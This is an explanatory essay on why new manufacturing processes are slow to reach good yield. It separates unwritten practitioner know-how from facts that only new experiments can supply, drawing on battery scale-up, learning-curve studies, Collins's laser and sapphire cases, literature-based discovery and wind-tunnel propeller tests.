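# Unwritten human know-how and facts that only new experiments can supply: which kind slows manufacturing, and which AI could shortcut

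## What has to be known before a factory can make something well

Making a product in volume takes a design, equipment, materials, people and a lot of knowledge about how to run the process. When a factory starts on something new, part of that knowledge is missing, and much of the early output is scrap. Engineers and economists have studied this early period since the 1930s, mostly by measuring how fast costs fall or quality rises. They know less about what the staff learn in that time. What they learn may include skills that experienced people elsewhere have but never wrote down, and facts that nobody knows yet because nobody has run the process before.

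### From laboratory sample to volume production

The sodium-ion battery is a useful example to follow because manufacturers are scaling it up now. It works like the lithium-ion battery in a phone or an electric car, except that sodium ions move between its electrodes. Sodium is more abundant than lithium, and the cells can be made with much of the same equipment. Li (2026) reported in *CATL turns sodium-ion batteries into lithium hedge for EVs and grid storage* that CATL, a Chinese battery maker, planned to put sodium-ion batteries in 10,000 to 20,000 electric vehicles this year. Qi (2026) reported in *China's CATL bets big on sodium-ion batteries amid lithium volatility* that the company was also spending US$742 million to raise output as it launched its first sodium-based storage system.

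A new battery begins as a few grams of powder in a laboratory. A chemist mixes it into a slurry, spreads it on metal foil, dries it, cuts it and assembles a cell by hand. If the cell stores as much charge as hoped, the chemistry works. Mass-producing the cell is a different problem. Attia, Moch and Herring (2024), in *Challenges and opportunities for high-quality battery production at scale*, put the output of one large lithium-ion factory at six million cells a day, nearly 70 a second, each built to tolerances of a few microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

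A factory needs a process recipe, which specifies the materials, settings and sequence of steps for making the product. For a battery, *Advanced lithium-ion battery process manufacturing equipment for gigafactories* includes humidity, processing speed, the order in which workers add materials, the thickness of the slurry, coating, drying and cutting among the things to control. There can be hundreds or thousands of adjustable quantities, and the published version of *Challenges and opportunities for high-quality battery production at scale* notes that engineers often do not know which matter most. *Opportunities for real-time process control of electrode properties in lithium-ion battery manufacturing* (2025) describes how plants commonly find a recipe by trial and error and then keep it fixed. Most checks on the electrode happen only after it is made, so a bad setting can waste a lot of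 material before anyone notices.

A laboratory's recipe usually has to change when production moves to a factory. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) points out that highly trained people write the recipe while working with small batches and very good equipment. The commercial plant has an ordinary workforce, large batches and machines that often cannot hold the tolerances the recipe calls for. Going from 10 grams of a chemical to 10 kilograms also takes more than multiplying every specification by a thousand. Sodium-ion battery makers have met this problem with the powder for the positive electrode. Participants at a Stanford University industry forum warned that a manufacturer cannot just build a bigger reactor or kiln and has to buy more of the same size, which changes the economics (notes appended to Yao, Benson and Chueh, 2024, *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?*).

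Yield is the share of units started that are good enough to use or sell. In chipmaking, yields of new processes sometimes start well below 50 percent, and Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, value one percentage point at millions of dollars a month. For batteries, the published article gives scrap rates from under 5 percent to as high as 90 percent during the early period. The advice from the Stanford forum was to expect a yield below 50 percent for at least the first year of coating electrodes. This is a rule of thumb from an unattributed discussion, but it is consistent with the published range.

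If a small share of bad cells leaves the factory, it can disable a much larger share of battery packs. For packs that one dead cell can disable, Attia and colleagues calculate the pack's reliability as the cell's reliability raised to the power of the number of cells. A pack of 100 cells, each 99.9 percent reliable, is then about 90 percent reliable.

The months of poor yield fall within the production ramp, the period between the end of a process's development and its running at full volume. Firms often start the ramp before they understand the process because waiting would lose them sales. Terwiesch and Xu observe that in some high-technology industries, the window for selling a product has shrunk to less than a year. Staff must learn to carry out the existing recipe, but they also want to improve it, and each task interferes with the other. Terwiesch and Xu compare this to learning the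 piano, where practice improves one piece and switching to a harder piece sets the player back for a while. In their mathematical model, a plant's knowledge rises with the effort it puts into learning and falls with every change to the recipe, since a change makes part of what people learned irrelevant. The forum participants estimated that the setback at a large battery plant lasts weeks after a change of recipe and months after a change of chemistry.

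Much of the improvement during a ramp comes from experiments. Each round of experiments involves choosing tests, running them, measuring the results and deciding what to try next. Bohn and Lapré report that a round in a chip factory generally takes more than a month, even when test batches get priority at every machine. Experiments also occupy machines that could be making goods for sale. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* treats the choice between experimenting and producing as the central trade-off of the period, since high early prices make lost output expensive, but lessons learned early are useful for longer.

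A firm also can't always avoid the cost by experimenting somewhere cheaper. Bekaert, a large steel-wire producer, had a central research laboratory. Bohn and Lapré report that the laboratory's findings on average slowed learning in the factories, because its small-scale equipment differed too much from the real production lines. Bekaert eventually did most of its experiments on a special production line inside its home factory.

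Process noise, the variation between runs with the same settings, limits what a round of experiments can reveal because it hides the effect of a change. Suppose a new setting adds 1 percent to a cell's capacity, while capacity varies from cell to cell with a standard deviation of 2 percent. Engineers then need about 32 cells with the new setting and 32 without it before the expected difference is twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. If the standard deviation doubles to 4 percent, they need about 128 of each. If the variation is between batches, as forum participants reported for sodium-ion materials, extra cells from the same batch help little, and the team has to make more batches.

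This kind of noise is common even in well-funded plants. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* used yield data from five chip factories to simulate the same controlled experiments in each, and found high noise in all but the best.

### The learning curve

The best-known description of improvement in manufacturing leaves out all this detail. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. The points fell close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. The cost of the *n*th unit is *a* × *n*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* is a negative number, so every doubling of total output cuts unit cost by the same percentage. If each doubling cuts labour by 20 percent and the 100th airplane takes 100 hours, the 200th takes 80 hours and the 400th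 takes 64.

Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call this the learning curve, as people later did. Wright's list of causes included more proficient workers, but also fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the work.

The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into the theory of economic growth in 1962. Economists then often represented technical progress as a simple trend over time, and in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1971), a reprint of the original article, Arrow called such projections "basically a confession of ignorance". He instead attributed progress to experience, which he measured by accumulated investment. But a count of past output or investment is open to a similar complaint, because it measures how much experience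 a firm has had and not what anyone learned from it. The rate of improvement also varies. Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, cites a survey of more than 100 studies in which a doubling of output left unit cost anywhere from 55 percent to 108 percent of its earlier level, which means that cost sometimes rose.

Studies of particular factories have not given much support to the idea that productivity rises because workers get better with practice. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* examines the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War, where direct labour fell from 142,837 hours per airframe in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. A standard learning curve, in which hours fall by about 28 percent with each doubling of output, fits the record fairly well. Yet over those years most of the skilled craftsmen left for the war or for supervisory posts,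 and Boeing replaced them with recruits who had little or no factory experience. The airplane did not get simpler, and the plant and its equipment were largely in place by early 1942. Mishina credits the production system instead. Work moved through the building about three times as fast in 1944 as in late 1942, and the superintendent of tooling attributed much of the saving to parts that fitted without rework.

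Much finer data from a modern car plant showed a similar result. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through a factory that had just changed both its product and its production method. Defects started at around 70 per car and fell by more than 80 percent in eight weeks. Seven weeks in, the factory added a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first. Almost from the start, the second shift made fewer defects than the first. Most of what the plant had learned was by then in the equipment, the procedures and the organisation.

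A single curve can also combine different kinds of progress. The price of lithium-ion cells has fallen by about 21 percent with each doubling of output. When Yao and colleagues fitted separate curves to the materials inside the cell, all of them fell more slowly. They attribute the rest of the decline to better cell designs, which need less material per unit of energy stored. In chipmaking, *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traces the curve to deliberate efforts to raise yield. Earlier work had often treated the curve as a by-product of volume.

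This research is fairly informative about where the knowledge ended up, but much less so about where it came from. When a plant adopts a better drying temperature, an engineer may have remembered it from a previous employer, or the team may have found it by testing settings that nobody had ever tried. The cost falls by the same amount either way, so the two cases look the same on the graph.

### Two kinds of missing knowledge

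An experienced welder can tell from the sound of the arc and the look of the molten metal that a joint is going wrong, and corrects it by moving the torch a little faster or closer. No manual contains all of this, but an apprentice can learn much of it by watching, listening and practising. This is unwritten know-how, meaning knowledge that some people already use or could demonstrate but that nobody has recorded.

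Suppose the same welder is given an alloy that nobody has welded before. It may join cleanly, or it may crack as it cools. The welder and a metallurgist can each make an informed guess, but if theory and past results don't settle the question, someone has to weld a piece, let it cool, cut it open and look. Whether the alloy cracks is then an experimental unknown, a fact about a process that has to be measured because existing records, theory and practical experience don't settle it.

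A new sodium-ion factory probably lacks both unwritten know-how and facts that only experiments can supply. It can hire people who have learned a great deal about mixing, coating and assembly from years on lithium-ion lines. In their price forecasts, Yao and colleagues credit sodium-ion makers with all the industry's lithium-ion experience in cell assembly, but assume a low base of experience with hard carbon, the negative electrode material. One reviewer, Mrigi Munjal of MIT, cautioned that making sodium-ion cathode powders has been studied far less at scale than making their lithium-ion equivalents. Forum participants added that changing a material can drastically alter coating behaviour, and that the industry still lacks a good set of measurements for sodium-ion materials. Someone experienced in lithium-ion coating would bring useful habits, but would still have to run the coater to find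 out how the new slurry behaves.

An AI system might acquire unwritten know-how by observing skilled people, questioning them, or finding traces of their decisions in machine data, if it can get access to those people and data. Facts that seem to require new experiments are harder to acquire because nobody knows them yet. AI might work out some of them from existing theory and data, and find others in fewer rounds of testing by choosing better tests. The rest will have to wait for the results of physical experiments.

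Battery ageing is an example of that wait. A manufacturer may want a cell to keep 80 percent of its energy for eight years. Heat and rapid cycling can speed up the test, and early measurements can sometimes predict the outcome. But Attia and colleagues explain that some failures, such as a weld suddenly giving way, happen without a gradual decline to extrapolate from. If nobody knows at what point the weld will fail, the test has to run until it does.

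The two kinds of missing knowledge overlap somewhat. Bohn and Lapré note that training and transfer work only for knowledge that already exists and is accessible, and that even transferred knowledge almost always needs some local experiment before it works in a new plant. Still, the balance between the two kinds greatly affects how much AI could help. If ramps are slow mainly because newcomers lack know-how that veterans elsewhere already have, an AI that had absorbed the practice of many factories could start a new one close to full yield. If they are slow mainly because nobody has yet measured some facts about the process, the same AI would still need rounds of experiments, perhaps fewer, each lasting as long as the machines and materials require. The questions are therefore which kind of missing knowledge dominates production ramps and which kind AI can shortcut.

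## Know-how that people use but have not written down

Unwritten know-how is an ability that somebody has and no record describes. A drying temperature in a plant's database doesn't count, even if new staff never look it up, and neither does the best drying temperature for a slurry that nobody has coated.

The unwritten know-how that remains is of several kinds. An operator may have a trick she has never mentioned, or a feel for the right tension in a strip of foil. A whole shift may share a sense of which alarms can wait. A newcomer would have to learn each of these differently, and philosophers and sociologists have tried for decades to explain why.

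### Knowing and telling

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote the best-known line on the subject in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite examples were physical skills such as cycling. He had earlier worked out the rule that keeps a bicycle upright. For a given lean, the rider must steer along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the radius. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and one who did could not calculate fast enough to use it.

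Polanyi explained this by what people pay attention to. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes Polanyi's example of a carpenter driving a nail, who watches the nail and is aware of the hammer only in the background. A trained pianist likewise no longer thinks about the layout of the keys. Interviews with experts can disappoint partly because the experts stopped paying attention to the details long ago, which is part of what made them good.

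It may still be possible to find out the details. Polanyi accepted that motion studies could identify some of the muscle movements in a skill. He added only that people had the skill before the study and could have it without one.

Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, credits the English philosopher Gilbert Ryle with separating knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Someone can know that a weld needs a shielding gas, and even recite the whole welding manual, without being able to weld. Ryle argued that such an ability can't consist of facts that a person consults before acting, because choosing the right fact and applying it at the right moment also takes skill. If that skill consisted of facts too, the person would need further facts to apply those, and so on without end.

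Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that is different from the distinction between unwritten and written knowledge. An operator who has noticed that one supplier's foil tears in dry weather knows a fact, but as long as she has told nobody, that fact is still unwritten know-how.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, a division that fits factories better. The operator's knowledge about the foil is relational. She could tell people but hasn't, perhaps because nobody asked or because she would rather keep it to herself. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, which is held in the body and learned by practice. Cycling through traffic also takes collective knowledge, because the rider has to know when drivers in that city will give way. This is a matter of local custom,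 which can change, and people learn it by living among those who follow it.

Henry explains in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* that Collins wanted to separate what people could in principle spell out completely from what has to stay tacit. Relational knowledge can clearly be spelled out. So can somatic knowledge, in the sense that science can describe the mechanism even if the description doesn't help a human learner. Collins thought nobody knows how to spell out collective knowledge.

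### Building the TEA laser

Collins had started from a puzzle about a laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got one working above about half that pressure. At high pressure, an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The Canadians prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser's axis rather than along it. The device was called the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

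Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building a TEA laser reached seven British laboratories that had built one or were building one. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories learned from others that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period.

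One visit was often not enough. Scientists went home, failed, and then telephoned or went back. It also mattered whom they visited. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

Scientists kept some of the missing details out of their papers on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove that the scientists had succeeded, but never enough to let others repeat the work. Some scientists also answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who didn't know what to ask.

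Other omissions were innocent. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. But that lead was too long, and its inductance, which slows changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built the same frame.

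The builders themselves only partly understood the device, which affected what visitors could learn from them. One developer told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. One source laboratory passed on the equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed theirs roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that co-operation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

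The banister rail complicates the study's usual lesson, that people learn by personal contact. The source laboratory had a working laser and was willing to help, but it gave out wrong information about tolerances. Someone had to try a crude electrode to find out that it would work. After that, others could have learned this by visiting a laboratory where it was known.

Collins studied only one device, and he wrote that he had probably picked a field unusually well suited to his argument. The laser was new, so scientists could not have learned the skills as students, and the work was visibly manual. He also did not rule out building one from published sources. His accounts of those sources differ. In 1974 he reported that some scientists found the early articles more misleading than helpful, but in the 2021 interview he remembered very good information in the journals. If the articles were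 poor, that could explain part of the failure even if the skills involved could be written down. For example, a single sentence about the capacitor lead would have saved people a lot of trouble.

### Measuring the quality factor of sapphire

Nearly thirty years later, Collins studied a measurement that several good laboratories had failed to make. The quality factor, or *Q*, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. If a vibration of frequency *f* takes a time *τ* to fall to 37 percent of its starting amplitude, then *Q* = π*fτ*. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high *Q* for gravitational-wave detectors because they add less noise to the signal.

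For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. The crystals vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibration would take about 53 minutes to fall to 37 percent of its initial amplitude at the Russian figure, and about seven minutes at the best Western figure. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian result, and others suspected that the Russians had special crystals.

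The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to track how the ringing decays. Energy also leaks away through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, which lowers the reading.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a Glasgow University group's attempt to learn the method. In the summer of 1998 they spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group tried it on 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting past about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He brought another in June 1999. After another week's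 work they measured more than 100 million, and then got a similar value from an American-grown crystal. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The American crystal makes it unlikely that the Russians' material was the secret, and the Stanford result suggests that the skill had moved to Glasgow. Personal contact was not the only way to obtain the Russian values, though. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced them independently.

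Collins describes five reasons why this knowledge isn't passed on in writing. The simplest is concealment, where experimenters keep their tricks to themselves or journals don't give them room for details. The next is what he calls mismatched salience, where a difficult experiment has so many variables that two groups pay attention to different ones. The Glasgow group hung their crystals on long threads because full-size detectors would use long ones. Checkhov used very short threads, which are less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and draw off its energy. Braginsky and his colleagues had printed a diagram with a short thread in their book, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was only schematic. Checkhov also spent half as long pumping out the air and saved the best vacuum for the final run, so he could make more attempts.

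Some knowledge is ostensive, meaning that someone has to point to it or let the learner feel it. The Moscow group's book said that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important and suggested pork fat, but the right amount was hard to specify. Checkhov rubbed lard into a thick silk thread, wiped it, and hung the crystal from it, which left a faint ring of grease. He then rehung the crystal on a finer thread that sat in the ring. A Glasgow experimenter who had learned this method could judge by looking at the ring whether there was enough grease, but had no words or units for the right quantity. Checkhov's other method was to draw the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group tried this too and found that only some people had suitable skin, and their notebook came to record whose grease was on which thread.

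Knowledge can also go unrecognized, as when an experimenter does something the right way without realizing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Collins's last category is uncognized knowledge, which people use without knowing how they do it, much as native speakers use grammar. Others acquire it only by apprenticeship and imitation. Collins found no sign that uncognized knowledge passed from Moscow to Glasgow, since both groups had grown up in the same broad scientific culture.

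Unrecognized knowledge is close to the kind of fact that only experiments can supply. A habit is unwritten know-how, because someone practises it and others can copy it, but nobody may know that it matters. This causes no trouble while everyone keeps doing the same thing. When conditions change, nobody can say which habits to preserve, as American engineers found when they tried to remake Fogbank, a nuclear-weapons material. Engineers then have to run tests as well as ask experienced workers.

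The Glasgow scientists thought they had mainly learned patience. Before, they would have accepted a value after a morning of runs that agreed. Checkhov went on for days, changing the clamp and thread by tiny amounts. Collins suggests that scientists could write this kind of knowledge down quite easily, by reporting how many attempts a result first took and how many it usually takes now. A newcomer who reads that success took 165 runs still lacks the skill, but knows not to give up after 20.

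### The dispute over codification

Codification means putting knowledge into a form, such as text, drawings, data or code, that others can use without help from the person who holds it. Around 2000, economists argued over how much of the knowledge people called tacit was simply uncodified. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) thought that their colleagues used "tacit" too broadly, for anything that wasn't written down.

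According to Kimble, Cowan and colleagues divide knowledge into what people have articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what nobody can articulate. They set the last aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on what people could articulate. Sometimes a written source does exist, but the members of a group know it so well that they never open it. A visitor who sees them working without a manual concludes that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues believed that many well-known studies of tacit knowledge had made this mistake.

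Where no written source exists, they regard writing one as an investment that people make if the benefits exceed the costs. In *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, Cowan and Foray (1997) had earlier divided the work into building a model of the activity, creating a language to describe it, and writing the messages. They judged that recent technical change had generally made this work cheaper.

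Suppose a manual for a coating line takes 2,000 hours to write and 200 hours a year to keep up to date, and saves each new plant 500 hours of training. Over five years the manual takes 3,000 hours of work, so it saves time overall only if more than six plants use it. A company with two plants would leave the knowledge in its operators' heads, even if they could write it all down. Kimble notes that upkeep is especially expensive for a new activity whose terms and contents have not settled. A production ramp fits that description because the recipe keeps changing, so a manual goes out of date soonest when new staff could use one most.

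Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, made three objections to the work of Cowan and colleagues. They argued that it did not properly separate knowledge about the world from skill, that it treated knowledge as either codifiable or not, when most useful knowledge is mixed and can rarely be completely codified without changing, and that it assumed codifying is always progress. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, also criticized the sharp division between tacit and codified knowledge, drawing on John Searle's philosophy and on biological accounts of the mind.

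A related objection, which Kimble takes from Paul Duguid, is that instructions are useful only to someone who can interpret them. If interpreting them requires more instructions, those need interpreting too, and the regress stops only with a person who already knows how to do something. Ryle had made much the same argument about acting on facts. Polanyi similarly thought that maps and formulas were meaningless without the unspoken knowledge of the people using them.

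The TEA laser is a small test of both positions. By 1974 a journal article had described one version of the laser in exceptional detail, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. This supports the economists, since someone had taken the trouble to write nearly everything down. An American university group set out to build the laser from the article, and began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them.

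Economists never quite settled the argument. In *The “codification debate” revisited*, Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007) thought it had reached an impasse, and proposed distinguishing types of tacit knowledge before asking whether people could codify them. This seems right, because the length of a capacitor lead fits the economists' account, while the right amount of grease fits the critics' better.

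The more useful evidence for manufacturing may be Balconi's (2002) *Tacitness, codification of technological knowledge and the organisation of industry*, which examined the steel, semiconductor and mechanical industries after firms had spent two decades codifying a great deal of their knowledge. Tacit knowledge was still crucial, but it now lay mainly in how people solved problems and interpreted data. Staff need both skills constantly during a production ramp, when the written procedure is in place but the yield is still bad.

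### The practitioner test

For a new factory, whether it can get a piece of knowledge matters more than whether anyone could write it down. It is therefore more practical to classify knowledge by how the factory could get it. Unwritten know-how can be obtained just by watching, recording or questioning existing practitioners, while an experimental unknown can't be obtained that way or from records or theory.

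The test assumes that practitioners anywhere, not only those in the building, are willing to help, because otherwise every trade secret would count as an unknown fact of nature. It also allows the learner to practise. Practice can look a lot like experiment, since in both a person tries something, fails and tries again, but in practice someone could already tell the learner that an attempt is wrong, and why. A teacher can do this for an apprentice welder, but nobody can do it for the first person to weld a new alloy.

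The position of the capacitor lead is unwritten know-how, since one photograph would have been enough to convey it. So is the ring of grease, although the learner has to see it done and then practise. But the Glasgow laboratory could only find out by experiment which of its members had suitable skin. Checkhov could show them the method, but he couldn't have known whose grease would work, so they had to try each person. The tolerance of the laser electrodes was also an experimental unknown until somebody tried a rough one, and from then on it was know-how. An experimental unknown in one plant becomes unwritten know-how as soon as its staff have found the answer and failed to record it.

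People can pass on only part of the know-how they don't realize they have. A newcomer who copies everything a practitioner does will pick up the important habits along with the pointless ones, and so may a machine that learns from demonstrations. But this works only if the copy includes everything that matters, and a camera pointed at an operator's hands won't record the humidity of the room. If a new plant has different equipment, exact copying is impossible, and the staff must find out which habits the process depends on.

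Knowledge that passes the test can also be slow to acquire. The Glasgow group needed three weeks of working side by side with a teacher, spread over a year, to learn how to hang a crystal from a thread, even though the teacher was willing and the group had a well-equipped laboratory and long experience in the same field.

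## Facts about a new process that nobody knows yet

A factory's engineers could question every willing expert, read every relevant record and still have questions about a new process. They can answer some of these by reasoning or calculation. Suppose a supplier's data sheet gives the temperature at which a battery's binder, the glue that holds the powder to the foil, starts to soften, and a dryer's manual gives the temperature that the coating reaches at full speed. If the coating gets hotter than the softening point, the binder will soften, even if nobody has compared the two documents. This is an implied fact, one that nobody has stated but that follows from existing data or theory.

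It is harder to say whether the softened coating will peel when a machine cuts the foil. If no record, theory or practitioner can answer that question, it is an experimental unknown, like how the first weld in a new alloy will turn out.

When nobody can answer a question about a new process, engineers may not know at first whether the answer is implied by existing knowledge or requires a new experiment. The difference matters because finding an implied answer takes only reading and computing, which a fast AI could do quickly.

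### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The standard example of an implied fact comes from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two sets of medical articles. One set of 25 described how fish oil in the diet changes the blood, and another set of 34 discussed how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. Together the articles implied that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had yet suggested in print. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) gives one of the links between the two sets. A fatty acid in fish oil can make blood less viscous, and researchers had separately reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients.

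Swanson called this undiscovered public knowledge. All the facts had been published, but specialists read the journals of their own field and had little reason to combine those facts.

Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on Raynaud's patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes the trial, in which 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The doctors cooled the patients' fingers in water baths and timed how long the blood took to stop flowing. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the doctors could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease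 did not benefit.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his approach. That seems fair, although the trial was small. The trial also suggests that the benefit was only partly an implied fact. Even if fish oil thins the blood and thinner blood helps Raynaud's patients, fish oil may fail to help them, because the effect may be too weak or something else may cancel it. Swanson and Smalheiser accepted this, and wrote that they aimed to draw attention to a connection worth investigating, not to prove it. The published articles implied that fish oil was worth a trial, but whether it worked, and for which patients, was an experimental unknown until the doctors ran one.

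The idea may not have been new, either. Swanson and Smalheiser pointed out that somebody may still have privately thought of a connection that is missing from print. The Albany doctors gave their own physiological reason for expecting a benefit. If a doctor had already been prescribing fish oil and seeing it work, the answer would have been unwritten know-how, and asking that doctor could have replaced the library search.

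Undiscovered knowledge of this kind can take other forms. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, also included hidden evidence against a hypothesis, and many weak results that add up to a strong one. Swanson and Smalheiser later gave an example of a hidden objection, in which doctors had evidence that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but articles elsewhere implied that another of its effects could make patients' thinking worse. In the same way, a factory's engineers could miss the reason a recipe will fail if it is in a journal they don't read.

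Finding the right connection takes the most work. The medical database that Swanson and Smalheiser searched held 8 million records, which makes about 32 trillion pairs. Reading them all at one pair a second would take about a million years. Software can narrow this down, but it doesn't necessarily put the best candidates near the top. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible links to Raynaud's by how many intermediate topics they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more elaborate measure put it 1,512th. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues add that the more surprising a proposed connection is, the less likely it is to be true. They counted roughly 25 published hypotheses from the main groups using such methods, and experiments later confirmed some of them.

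### Testing propellers

Airplane designers in the First World War needed facts about propellers that they could not have found in any library. A propeller's performance depends on the twist, width, outline and cross-section of its blades, and on the speeds of the airplane and the engine. Engineers had a theory that treated each slice of a blade as a small wing and added up the forces, but it needed several corrections, which rested on either experimental data or shaky assumptions. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* called the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory".

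William Durand and Everett Lesley, engineers at Stanford University, therefore tested propellers in a wind tunnel. Painter (2023) reports in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* that they tested 125 propellers between 1916 and 1926, and that aircraft engineers used the resulting data catalogue for many years.

In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, Durand explains how they chose the first 48 model propellers. The pitch of a propeller is the distance it would advance in one turn if the air did not give way. They chose three pitches (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of the diameter), two ways of varying the pitch along the blade, two blade widths, two outlines and two cross-sections. Making every combination took 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 wooden models, each three feet across. They ran each one at a range of speeds and measured its thrust and the torque needed to turn it.

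Engineers call this method parameter variation. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, made the propeller tests a case study in his 1990 book on what engineers know. He was interested in how the tests had produced reliable knowledge without an adequate theory. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, he cited the psychologist Donald Campbell's view that to get brand-new knowledge, "you simply have to try things". Campbell called such trials blind. Vincenti explained that this meant engineers can't foresee the outcome, not that they choose what to try at random.

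Even an incomplete theory saved Durand and Lesley a lot of work. They assumed that thrust grows with the square of the speed and the square of the diameter as long as *V*/(*ND*) stays the same, where *V* is the forward speed, *N* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter. On this assumption, a nine-foot propeller on an airplane flying at 120 miles an hour produces 81 times the thrust of a three-foot model of the same shape turning at the same rate in a 40-mile-an-hour wind. The engineers checked the assumption by building one shape in four sizes, from 30 to 48 inches, and got nearly the same curves. Without such a rule, they would have had to test every shape at every size, which for four sizes would have meant 192 models instead of 48.

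The performance of a large propeller was partly an implied fact, since anyone could calculate it once a small model had been tested in the tunnel. The small model's performance had to be measured. Once the results were in the catalogue, a designer who wanted a pitch of 0.8 could estimate its performance from the results for 0.7 and 0.9.

Whether theory settles a question also depends on how exact an answer the engineers need. The wing theory might be accurate enough to rule out a bad propeller but too rough to choose between two good ones. In a battery plant, a calculation that gives the best drying temperature to within 20 degrees will save some experiments. But if the coating cracks when the temperature is five degrees off, the staff still have to run the dryer to find the right temperature.

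Theory can also lead engineers to the wrong design. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes an example from Vincenti's work as a research engineer in the 1940s. A new theory of supersonic flight predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part, a ridge running along the wing, was moved well forward. Vincenti's group built one wing with the ridge a fifth of the way back and another with it halfway back. In the wind tunnel, the wing with the forward ridge had more drag.

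The theory ignored friction. Smooth airflow causes much less friction than turbulent airflow, but it was extremely hard to predict where the flow would become turbulent. The group spent about a month adapting a British technique to see where this happened. They coated the wings with a liquid that dries faster under turbulent air, and found smooth flow over about three-quarters of the wing with the middle ridge but only a quarter of the other.

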